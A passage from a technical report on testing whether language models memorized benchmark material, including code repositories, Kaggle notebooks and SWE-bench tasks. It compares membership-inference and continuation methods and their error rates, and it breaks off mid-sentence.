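None of these studies tried to determine whether a model had trained on a whole repository. Puerto and colleagues tested individual GitHub documents and random collections of them, and detection was at chance for all three models. After they further trained Pythia 2.8B on GitHub documents for four epochs, the AUC rose to 0.579 for one document and 0.885 for a collection of 500. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) used single Python files from GitHub. These results suggest that pooling documents can work on code after enough exposure, but they don't provide an error rate for deciding whether a model trained on a particular project.

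The methods for papers would need some changes to work on repositories. An evaluator should first remove predictable code and copies of other projects, then score each file separately so that one huge file doesn't dominate the result. Files in the same repository share libraries, names and style, so their scores are correlated, as are the scores of passages from the same paper. The evaluator therefore needs many comparison repositories to estimate the false-positive rate, and a thousand files from one private project can't replace them.

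An average can also hide partial exposure. Suppose a repository has 200 files, the model trained on 10 of them, and this shifted the scores of those 10 by one standard deviation. The average shift across all 200 files is only 0.05 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1 between files, the AUC for the whole repository would again be about 0.54. It would be better to report the highest-scoring files as well as the average, and to compare them with the highest-scoring files in repositories of similar size.

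When CoDeC is applied to code, a file in the prompt may define functions that the file being tested calls, which can make the tested file much easier to predict. This could lower the contamination score even if the model had trained on both files. Using files from different repositories as context would reduce the problem, but the score would then describe a collection of projects instead of one.

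Kaggle forum posts may be easier to test than papers or repositories. The closest material in the OLMo 2 experiment was StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic. Using the twin as a reference and a cutoff set on other StackExchange posts, Banaei and colleagues identified 52% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.5% for arXiv papers. The test may identify a smaller share of winners' posts, because they are often longer and less uniform. An evaluator could pool posts from different competitions, but should combine the posts from each competition into one score, because several posts about the same winning method are not independent evidence.

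## Separating memorized code from predictable code

A typical Kaggle notebook imports pandas, reads a CSV file, trains a model in a loop and plots the results. Thousands of other notebooks do the same with almost identical code, so a model can predict most of a notebook it has never seen. This boilerplate can hide memorization in probability scores and look like memorization in completion tests.

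### How boilerplate distorts the tests

As an invented example, suppose a notebook has 100 tokens. A model gives each boilerplate token a probability of 0.95 (log-probability −0.051), whether or not it was trained on the notebook. It gives each distinctive token, such as an unusual constant, a probability of 0.5 (log-probability −0.693) if it has memorized the notebook and 0.05 (log-probability −2.996) if it has not.

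A memorized notebook with 20 distinctive tokens then has an average log-probability of (80 × −0.051 + 20 × −0.693)/100 = −0.18. An unseen notebook with only 5 distinctive tokens averages (95 × −0.051 + 5 × −2.996)/100 = −0.20.

| Score | Memorized, 20 distinctive tokens | Unseen, 5 distinctive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Mean probability | 0.860 | 0.905 |
| Average log-probability of the lowest 20% of tokens | −0.69 | −0.79 |
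| Average log-probability of the distinctive tokens | −0.69 | −3.00 |

The first score barely separates the two notebooks. If the unseen one had 4 distinctive tokens instead of 5, its average would be −0.17, and it would look more familiar than the memorized one. It already looks more familiar by mean probability, which Chan and colleagues used for their familiarity test in MLE-bench. Min-K% with K = 20 hardly helps, because 15 of the 20 least probable tokens in the unseen notebook are boilerplate. K = 5 would work here, but an evaluator can't choose the right K without knowing how many tokens are distinctive.

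Completion tests have a similar problem. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) argued against fuzzy matching, which counts a completion as memorized if it shares short runs of tokens with the training data. A programming language's syntax and idioms produce many such runs in code that nobody copied. The study instead used Simian, a tool for finding duplicated code, and counted only passages that were identical apart from layout and comments.

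In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) measured how much code a model can complete without having seen it. They gave nine open models the corrected files from five collections of real software bugs, along with files from 2024 repositories that the models had probably not seen. At several points in each file, the model had to predict the next five tokens exactly. On the 2024 repositories, the models still succeeded 47% of the time for Java and 48% for Python.

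The table compares the new Java files with Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs.

| Model | Five-token matches, Defects4J | Five-token matches, new Java files | Average loss, Defects4J | Average loss, new Java files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 82% | 48% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 64% | 53% | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 41% | 0.53 | 1.03 |

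CodeGen's results are hard to explain without memorization. The smaller gaps are more ambiguous, because the new files may be less like the models' training data. Even a large gap doesn't show that a model memorized the bug fixes. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model trained on the faulty file would also predict most of the corrected one.

Exact matching can also miss a correct completion. In one file, Llama 3.1 70B put a line break inside the opening of a function definition, and the test counted the run as wrong.

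### General-purpose detectors on code

Li, Wei and colleagues, in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025, revised 2026), tested nine detectors on eight code models. Their benchmark, CodeSnitch, has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half are members, meaning code from the training data, and come from The Stack and the DeepSeek-Coder models' training corpus. The non-members, which the models are unlikely to have trained on, come from popular repositories created after January 1, 2024, and from other recent code changes.

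| Detector | What it measures | Average AUC on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How predictable the function is | 0.612 |
| Min-K% (K = 30) | Its least probable tokens | 0.608 |
| Zlib | Predictability, adjusted for compressed size | 0.589 |
| Reference | The difference from a smaller model | 0.583 |
| Neighbor | The difference from slightly altered copies | 0.574 |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | How far harmless edits change the completion | 0.565 |
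| CodeMI | The rank of each true token among the model's guesses | 0.511 |
| ReCaLL | The effect of putting unseen functions in front | 0.796 |

The ninth detector, Min-K%++, averaged 0.595 with K = 30. CodeMI, the method from *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, performed close to chance here.

Even these modest figures probably overstate how well the detectors recognize training data, because the non-members are newer than the members. No public documentation shows that the two CodeLlama models were trained on CodeSnitch's members, yet perplexity had its highest AUCs on them, 0.650 and 0.653. When Li, Wei and colleagues replaced the non-members with ones from 2026 and kept the members and models the same, the average AUC for perplexity rose from 0.578 to 0.738.

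ReCaLL's lead has a similar weakness. The method puts 12 non-member functions before the function it tests. Those 12 functions were also recent, so they may have helped the models predict other recent code. Using functions from different repositories made almost no difference, but those repositories were recent too.

### Masking the boilerplate

The most direct remedy is to leave boilerplate out of the score. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, do this with SynPrune, a membership test for code that prunes syntax tokens. For a notebook, an evaluator would also have to remove conventional library calls:

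1. Run the whole notebook through the model and save the log-probability of every token. Masked text still has to be in the context, since deleting it would make the rest harder to predict.
2. Mark the tokens that the language's grammar dictates, such as "in" after "for" in a Python loop.
3. Mark runs of tokens that occur in many unrelated notebooks, such as the usual imports and plotting commands.
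4. Average the log-probabilities of the unmarked tokens, and do the same for the comparison notebooks.

In the worked example, this turns a difference of 0.02 into one of 2.3. But using the tested model's own probabilities to decide what counts as boilerplate would hide evidence of memorization, because memorized tokens also have high probabilities.

Masking leaves fewer tokens, which makes the score noisier. The unseen notebook in the example has only five left, so one lucky guess could change its average considerably. The remaining tokens also aren't equally informative. Li, Wei and colleagues found that a variable's name tends to have a low probability where it first appears, in both members and non-members. They suggest this is why Min-K% did no better than perplexity on code. Masking can also discard an unusual combination of ordinary lines, which may be the most distinctive part of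 a winning solution.

### Subtracting another model's score

A reference model can correct for boilerplate without anyone labeling it. If the reference model has seen neither notebook and gives the same probabilities as an unexposed model would, subtracting its average log-probability from the tested model's leaves 0.46 for the memorized notebook and zero for the unseen one.

As with prose, a suitable reference model is hard to find. Li, Wei and colleagues used smaller models from the same families, such as StarCoder2-3B for StarCoder2-7B. The results were weak, with an AUC of 0.494 for CodeLlama, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute this to how well both models predict common code. Another likely reason is that models from one family share much of their training data, so subtracting the smaller model's score removes some of the signal of memorization along with the effect of boilerplate.

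Other models can also provide a baseline for written output. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build 186 programs from specifications, each based on a public repository, and measured what share of the 12-token runs in an agent's code also appeared in the original. The share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks for each of three Claude models, and on none for eight other models. Boilerplate alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because all the models had the same programs to write. However, a model whose coding habits happen to resemble the original author's would also show more overlap.

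### Comparing a file with rewritten copies

An evaluator can also compare the file with copies that are worded differently but do the same thing. If the model memorized the file, the original should be easier to predict than the copies. The boilerplate is nearly the same in every version, so it mostly cancels out.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, developed a test that needs no cutoff:

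1. A language model writes ten variants of the file, with new names for the functions and variables. If the sample includes test cases, the inputs and outputs change too.
2. The evaluator measures the perplexity of the original and of each variant.
3. The test flags the file if the original has the lowest perplexity of all eleven.

If token probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator gives the model the first part of each version and checks how closely the model's completion matches the rest of that version. The test flags the file if the match is closest for the original.

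For example, one function calculates how large a ship must be to deliver its cargo within a given number of days. The original had a perplexity of 1.71, while its ten variants had perplexities from 2.03 to 2.76.

Li, Fan and colleagues measured accuracy by further training two models on half of a set of programming problems from the APPS benchmark, mixed with five times as much web text. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B as F1 scores, which combine precision with the true-positive rate. Each score averages the F1 for members (problems used in training) and non-members, so a test that always gives the same answer would score about 33.

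| Passes through the data | With token probabilities | With written output only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 53 |
| 3 | 89 | 66 |
| 5 | 90 | 82 |

An ordinary perplexity test scored only 35 after one pass, but it is a poor baseline. A score that low means the test classified nearly every problem the same way, probably because the cutoff was badly placed.

A more serious problem is that machine-made names, like paraphrases of prose, are often less natural than the author's own, so the original may be the easiest version to predict even for a model that has never seen it. The researchers could not measure how often this happens because they had first removed every problem whose original already had the lowest perplexity, in order to exclude problems the models might have seen. This also removed likely false positives.

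Their results on ordinary benchmarks suggest there are many. If the original were no easier than its variants, it would come first about once in eleven times, or 9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged 93% of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks published in 2024. For CodeLlama-7B, the version without token probabilities flagged 50% of the same benchmark, although Ramos and colleagues list that model's training cutoff as 2023. Some tasks may reuse older code, but that probably doesn't account for half of the benchmark.

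An evaluator can partly correct for this by running the same test on unseen files and counting how often the original ranks first. If that happens for 40% of unseen files, a single flagged file is weak evidence of memorization. A reference model also helps, since it too should assign the original a higher probability if the names are merely more natural.

Another difficulty is that memorization can carry over to the renamed copy. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, training models on altered code and testing them with the original. They applied 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change to Java files, such as turning "for" loops into "while" loops, and fine-tuned eight code models on the results. The table shows the effect of replacing variable names with random strings.

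| Model | AUC of average loss, trained on the original | AUC of average loss, trained on the renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| CodeGPT | 0.969 | 0.889 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.985 | 0.937 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.915 | 0.906 |

Renaming reduced detection more than any other change for most of the models. The drop for DeepSeek-Coder was the biggest in the study, while the two 7B models hardly changed. Applying all the changes together did not reduce detection further. A renamed copy is therefore not equivalent to an unseen file, and a test that treats it as one may miss memorization, particularly in larger models. These models were fine-tuned on the files for two to five passes, so the AUCs are far higher than an evaluator should expect for pretraining data.

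The programmers Yang and colleagues consulted also agreed that renaming makes code less natural. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their agreement that random names made the code harder to read or broke coding conventions at 3.5 on average.

On CodeSnitch, altering the training code also made it harder to detect from a model's scores. When Li, Wei and colleagues renamed the identifiers in the member functions but left the non-members unchanged, the AUC of perplexity on StarCoder2-7B fell from 0.608 to 0.548. When they also rewrote some statements, it fell to 0.466, which means the altered training code tended to have higher perplexity than code the model had never seen. An evaluator should alter both groups in the same way.

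### Robustness to edits as a sign of memorization

Some tests measure how edits change a model's answers rather than its token probabilities. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks that start from code, they randomly renamed more and more of the variables. For tasks described in English, they used paraphrases increasingly different from the original. Each model answered every version three times, and they defined its sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next.

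A model that relies on memory should fail abruptly when the wording changes. StarCoder's sensitivity to such changes was about 0.8 on APPS, far above that of the other models, and its training data included APPS. But the training data also included another benchmark, CodeContest, on which StarCoder showed no similar peak.

The bug-fixing results are harder to interpret. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security patches. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general skills instead of memorizing these benchmarks. But Ramos and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorization on Defects4J, and 80% of its repositories are in The Stack.

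Both results could be right. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model trained on many copies of the same code may become less sensitive to small changes in it. They also acknowledge that high sensitivity may only mean that the model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered task. So neither a high nor a low sensitivity score is good evidence on its own.

*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) relies on the opposite assumption. Its method, AdvPrompt-MIA, inserts harmless code, such as unused variables and branches that never run, and treats stable predictions as a sign of training. Its average AUC of 0.565 on CodeSnitch gives little support to that assumption either. An evaluator who wants to use robustness to edits should first test the model on code known to be in or out of its training data, to check whether stable predictions suggest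 that it was trained on the code or that it wasn't.

### Undoing edits before scoring

Sometimes the evaluator's copy is an edited version of the file in the training data. Li, Wei and colleagues tried to reverse such edits by having a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite every function in a conventional style before scoring. The rewriting took about 0.8 seconds per function. When members had both renamed identifiers and rewritten statements, it raised the AUC by 0.138 for perplexity and 0.125 for ReCaLL.

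But on unedited code, the same step lowered ReCaLL's AUC by 0.047. Rewriting code in a conventional style also removes odd names and formatting, which may be the best evidence of memorization, so it is better to score the original file first and use the rewritten version as a second test.

### Targeting arbitrary details

Some details of a program have no effect on how well it works, such as a typo in a comment or the choice of random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. A model can't work them out from the task, so predicting them is much better evidence of memorization than predicting a training loop. An evaluator can test them in four steps:

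1. List details that the author could easily have chosen differently, such as odd constants, jokes in comments and misspelt names.
2. Search public code for each one, and discard those that also occur in unrelated files. Many programmers use 42 as a random seed, so it is useless here.
3. Give the model the file up to the point where the detail first appears, and read off the probability of what comes next. Later appearances don't count, because the model can copy them from the prompt.
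4. Compare this with the probability that a reference model gives, and with the probabilities of other plausible values.

Suppose the seed is 48217, and the tested model gives the whole number a probability of 0.3 while the reference model gives it 0.00001. The log-probabilities differ by 10.3. Each memorized token in the notebook example contributed a difference of 2.3, so this one number contributes more than four of those tokens combined.

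In a good natural example from Defects4J, Ramos and colleagues gave CodeGen the beginning of a corrected Java function that replaces text. The model produced the next 12 lines exactly, including a comment about assuming three matches and another about capping an increase at 20%. A competent programmer might have written similar code, but would be very unlikely to choose the same numbers and wording.

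A model can also reproduce the arbitrary choices in a program's logic while changing its wording. In their 2026 study of code models, Meeus and colleagues used a language model to select functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. In one case, OLMo-3-32B reproduced a function's hard-coded rules in restructured code that behaved like the original in 80% of test runs, compared with none for the reference model's version.

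The main limitation of this method is that it doesn't work on all code. Many files contain few arbitrary details, and the model's developer may have removed comments or renamed variables before training. A model may also have learned a competition winner's method but not the random seed. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model hasn't seen the code just because it fails to predict such details.

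## Testing recall of text through an interface that hides probabilities

Many commercial interfaces return only the text a model generates, which rules out most of the tests described so far. An evaluator can still show the model the opening of a passage, ask it to continue, and measure how much of the original text it reproduces.

### The basic continuation test

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used these steps:

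1. Split the passage in half by word count.
2. Show the model the first half, usually with an instruction to continue it.
3. Sample 50 to 100 continuations, each no longer than the second half.
4. Measure how much each continuation overlaps with the real second half, and keep the highest result.
5. Flag the passage if this result is above a cutoff.

To set the cutoff, an evaluator can run the first four steps on comparison texts and see how high unseen passages score.

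Two measures of overlap are common. The longest common substring is the longest run of words (or characters) that appears in both texts. N-gram coverage is the share of the real text that falls inside shared runs of at least a chosen length. Coverage counts all of these runs instead of only the longest, and it usually did better in the tests by Hallinan and colleagues.

Suppose the second half of a passage is "we train for 40 epochs with a batch size of 937 on one GPU" (an invented example). The table gives scores for two possible continuations. Coverage counts runs of three or more words.

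| Continuation | Coverage | Longest common substring |
|---|---|---|
| "we train for 40 epochs using a batch size of 937 on two GPUs" | 11 of 14 words (79%) | 6 words |
| "we train for 100 epochs with a batch size of 256 on one GPU" | 12 of 14 words (86%) | 6 words |

The second continuation gets both distinctive numbers wrong, yet it has higher coverage than the first and its longest common substring is the same length. Both measures are of little use for detecting memorization when any competent model could guess most of the passage.

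### Choosing the settings and the passage

A longer opening gives the model more context but leaves less text to test. When Hallinan and colleagues limited the continuation to the length of the missing text, showing half of the passage worked best. Results also improved with more samples.

Temperature controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating the request adds almost nothing. At 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A temperature of 1 worked best in tests on book excerpts with GPT-3.5, but the best settings for papers or code may differ. If a model has a 2% chance of reproducing a passage in one attempt, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts and 87% in 100. Extra attempts also raise the best score for unseen text, so every comparison text needs the same number of attempts.

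The choice of passage matters because a model can sometimes complete text it never trained on in that exact form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. With stricter filters that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the remaining completions came from near-copies or shorter overlapping passages, and others were simple patterns, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) includes a similar experiment on OLMo-2-1B and also lists boilerplate among the texts the model could complete.

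A good test passage contains details that nobody could work out from its opening. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies this idea to multiple-choice questions by asking models to reproduce a hidden wrong answer, since its wording doesn't follow from the question. Models still guessed some of the hidden answers in newly written problems, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. Evaluators therefore need new problems, or other texts the model hasn't seen, to measure how often guessing succeeds.

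For a paper, a description of an unusual experimental setup is a better test of recall than the abstract, which many websites copy. For a Kaggle post, the winner's account of a failed idea is better than an explanation of a standard model. The evaluator should also check that the opening doesn't contain the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review of SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug fixes, in which the issue text or comments already contained the solution for about a third of successful patches.

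### Error rates of the continuation test

The test looks much better on some datasets than on others. The table gives AUCs for n-gram coverage from Hallinan and colleagues.

| Members and non-members | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024 | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Training and test portions of the Pile | Pythia 12B | 0.54 |
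| Instruction data used and not used in fine-tuning | TÜLU-65B | 0.85 |

When the old and new texts came from the same articles, the AUC for GPT-4 fell from 0.84 to 0.57, so differences in topic probably explain much of the apparent success. The result on the Pile is close to chance. The fine-tuning result is more encouraging, but the non-members came from other instruction datasets, which may have been harder to predict anyway. On the book excerpts in BookMIA, coverage had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the model, and did no better than the blind baseline.

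These figures suggest that the test rarely sorts all documents correctly into members and non-members. It is more useful for finding the few passages that a model has memorized verbatim. A long, exact continuation full of arbitrary details is strong evidence of exposure, even if the model produces nothing similar for most members.

### Asking for one token at a time

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a more sensitive test for whole collections. It adapts CoDeC, which measures whether other texts from a collection help a model predict a given text, to interfaces without probabilities:

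1. For each of 100 documents, find the three most similar documents in the same collection and take 100 tokens from each as context.
2. Choose up to 16 positions in the document where a run of tokens also appears in the context, starting with the longest runs.
3. At each position, show the model the real text up to that point and ask for the next token, once with the context in front and once without it.
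4. Keep only the positions where the context changed a right guess to a wrong one or the reverse. The contamination score is the share of these changes that went from right to wrong.

As with CoDeC, the context mostly helps when the collection is new to the model, and disrupts correct guesses more often when the model already knows it. The context changed the result at only about 10% of positions, so by choosing positions well, Lau and colleagues needed about a third as many queries as they did when choosing at random. They call their selection rule LCS, for longest common subsequence, but it doesn't measure how much of a document the model reproduces.

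The test covered 11 open base models with known training data, and each model's cutoff was set using the other models' results on unseen collections. The plain continuation test in the table used a 50-token opening and one continuation at temperature 0.

| Test | Seen collections detected | Unseen collections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 116 of 129 (90%) | 9 of 179 (5%) |
| Plain continuation | 51 of 129 (40%) | 8 of 168 (5%) |
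| CoDeC, with token probabilities | 110 of 129 (85%) | 9 of 179 (5%) |
| Zlib, with token probabilities | 26 of 129 (20%) | 9 of 179 (5%) |

Each count is one model paired with one collection, so the same few collections appear many times. Six of the nine false positives, for example, came from a single set of patents from 2025. The unseen collections were also mostly newer than the seen ones, and a blind baseline could partly tell the two apart (AUC 0.72).

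Lau and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 collections, so that exposure did not depend on the kind of text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected 68% of the collections used for fine-tuning. This confirms that the test responds to training, although fine-tuning on a few small collections gives more concentrated exposure than pretraining does.

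The test is much weaker on single documents. On the original models, it detected only 17% of seen documents at a false-positive rate of 5%. An evaluator could use it to check whether a model trained on a conference's papers, but not whether it trained on a particular paper.

Even that may not work, because most of the 13 misses were arXiv papers from the Pile. The test must therefore have missed these papers for at least seven of the nine models trained on the Pile. Lau and colleagues give no reason, but one may be that most papers appear in the training data only a few times, while licence notices and popular code appear in thousands of copies. Another may be that papers share notation and stock phrases, so context from other papers may correct a model's guesses even on a paper it has seen, which would lower the contamination score. Papers also differ greatly in how predictable they are,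 which was a large source of error in the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

The test also gave unclear results on five recent models that Lau and colleagues queried through commercial interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, an effect of chat training that a later section covers. Without context, they produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but their scores were similar for old collections and texts from 2026. One explanation is that stronger models guess so many tokens correctly that context changes few of them.

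### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

An evaluator can have another model question the one under test instead of using a fixed opening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a bug report or feature request and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

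OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

The audit worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests.
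2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach in response to earlier answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the target had revealed and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in its questions.
5. People reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

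The published examples include one for each target model:

| Target | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task identifier and part of the description, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing | The right file and method, and both lines of code that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task identifier and a description of the behavior that the fix removed | The right file and method, the deleted code and the comment above it, word for word |
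| Gemini 3 Flash | The task identifier only | Details of the description, and the full fix with the right line numbers |

The Gemini example is the hardest to explain without memorization, because the question contained nothing about the bug. In the GPT-5.2 example, the hint reveals much of the solution. The added code's check for a missing password is more telling, because the hint doesn't mention it. GPT-5.2 placed the new lines earlier in the function than the original author did, although OpenAI describes the answer as the exact fix.

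The Claude example shows that the model had memorized part of Astropy, an astronomy library, but not necessarily the solution. The recited lines were in the library before the fix, which deleted them. A model could have learned them from an old copy of the repository without seeing the benchmark. For a replication task, reciting a paper's released code would be more serious, because that code is the solution.

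OpenAI reports that the same process found some contamination on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, but that the cases were much rarer and less severe, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic still screened SWE-bench Pro for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

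The examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how much of the benchmark was affected. OpenAI didn't publish the number of strong cases or run the audit on tasks that the models could not have seen. Without such tasks, nobody can tell how often 15 turns of questioning by a model that knows the answer would produce a false positive.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report memorization rates for the same benchmark in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece, from general to specific, and checked whether the model supplied details they hadn't yet revealed. For every model tested, they found evidence of memorization on more than 65% of tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled specific code from the fix or details of the tests. The larger figure is less convincing because it includes cases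 where the model only named the right file or function, and the study reports no results for this test on unseen tasks.

In a related experiment, they reworded the issues and renamed, reordered and rewrote the code without changing its behavior. Agents' success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the same changes did not reduce success on tasks created after the models' release. This suggests that familiarity with the original repositories had raised the SWE-bench Verified scores.

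### Naming the file from the issue text

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, measured how often a model can name a file that needs changing, given only the project's name and the issue text. OpenAI's o3 had the best result on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%. The abstract gives a maximum of 53% for tasks from other repositories, but the paper's chart shows up to 56% on a set of popular Python projects that includes numpy and pandas.

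Another explanation is that models can guess file names without having memorized them. An issue about validating usernames in Django probably concerns a file called "validators.py" in the folder for user accounts. Some issues state the path. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without issues that contained file paths or import statements. The table shows the results for o3.

| Tasks | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
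|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |
| C# projects | 30% | 18% |

The 50% on newer issues is a rough estimate of how far o3 can get by guessing and by knowing how the projects organize their files. Only the 20 points between that and its result on SWE-bench Verified are potential evidence that it memorized particular tasks. Some of this gap may have other causes. For example, when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it had engineers remove tasks with vague descriptions, which probably made the right file easier to guess. The gap could also understate memorization, because many of the newer issues may have been in the training data too. Liang and colleagues chose issues that mostly appeared after SWE-bench's cutoff, not after the models' training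 cutoffs.

Reproducing code is harder to explain as guessing. In a second test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. For Claude Opus 4, 35% of the five-token runs in its answers matched the fixed code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with a baseline of 18% on newer issues from the same projects, whose fixes the model is less likely to have seen.

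They also ran a continuation test, which gave the model the code just before each change. On 12 to 32% of tasks, depending on the model, it reproduced at least one changed section exactly. But a section can be a single line, and they did not run this test on newer tasks. The difference between old and new tasks in the function test is therefore stronger evidence of memorization.

### Why a failure to recall is weak evidence

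A model that doesn't reproduce a passage may still have trained on it, as the tests by Hayes and colleagues showed. Chat models can also fail to reproduce training text for other reasons.

A model may refuse to recite text that looks copyrighted. The provider may also run a separate filter that blocks output that too closely resembles existing text. Chan and colleagues ran into such a filter when they tried to include Gemini 1.5 Pro in MLE-bench. The interface repeatedly blocked the model's output as recitation, so they couldn't evaluate the model, even though they were running ordinary competition tasks rather than testing for memorization.

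A blocked reply is missing data, not a negative result. Suppose a model reproduces 5 of 100 passages and gives wrong continuations for 35, while a filter blocks the other 60. The model may be able to reproduce between 5% and 65% of the passages. Leaving out the blocked replies would give 12.5%, but this assumes that the filter blocks memorized and unmemorized passages equally often, which is unlikely. A blocked reply doesn't prove memorization either, because a licence notice or a common code snippet might also trigger the filter. An evaluator should report refusals and blocked replies separately, for both the suspect and comparison texts.

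A model may also answer in its own words. If a paper contains the phrase "halved the learning rate after every tenth epoch" and the model writes that the step size dropped by 50% every 10 epochs, it has recalled the method, but the two phrases have almost no words in common. Measures of word overlap would count this as a failure, so an evaluator also has to test whether the model recalls specific facts, such as reported scores and training settings.

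## Testing recall of reported results, hyperparameters and winning methods

An agent that has seen a winning solution can benefit from it without copying any of it. If it remembers which architecture won or which learning rate made training stable, it can skip hours of failed experiments. A closed-book test checks for this knowledge by having the model answer questions about a paper or solution without the document, a search engine or any other tool.

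How much a remembered fact helps an agent depends on the benchmark. In RECLAIM, remembering the target figure doesn't help because the task states it, but remembering a setting that appears only in the authors' code could. In ReplicationBench, an agent that remembers a masked result could simply submit it. In MLE-bench, remembering a method could win the agent a medal, while remembering a final score would only help it judge how much room for improvement is left.

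### Writing the questions

An evaluator can prepare a closed-book test in four steps:

1. Choose details that are specific, arbitrary and absent from the task statement. Good candidates are reported scores, unusual hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate) and odd steps in a winner's method.
2. Write down the accepted answers and the tolerance before querying the model. Otherwise it is tempting to count a near miss as a success.
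3. Ask each question several times, with all tools switched off.
4. Estimate how often someone who had never seen the document would answer correctly.

The table gives some questions about an invented paper.

| Question | Value as a test |
|---|---|
| Which optimizer did the authors use? | Poor, because most papers use Adam or a variant |
| What accuracy did the method reach? | None, if the task states it |
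| What was the learning rate? | Weak if it was 0.0001, good if it was 0.00037 |
| How many mislabelled images did the authors discard? | Good, because nobody could work out that it was 1,143 |

Ordinary hyperparameters are easy to guess. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about a paper that used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning, with a rank of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001. GPT-5 answered correctly when it had the paper's text. When it had only images of the pages, it gave a rank of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0005, which are just as plausible. A model that had never seen the paper could easily have picked the right pair by luck.

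Ye and colleagues had a language model draft extra tasks for ReplicationBench under rules that also suit recall questions. The answer could not be zero or easy to guess from background knowledge. A task based on a table had to cover several of its values, and a task based on a result with an uncertainty had to include the uncertainty.

The scoring rule should also stop a model from succeeding by listing many answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a closed-book test of obscure facts, fails any response that contains a wrong answer, even if it also includes a right one. It records partial recall when a response gives some of the correct answers and no wrong ones. This scoring is useful for papers whose numbers changed between preprint versions, since the evaluator can accept either number and note which one the model gave.

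### Allowing for lucky guesses

Suppose an evaluator asks for ten results from a paper, and a model that has never seen it has a probability *p* of guessing each one. If the guesses are independent, the probability of at least five correct answers is

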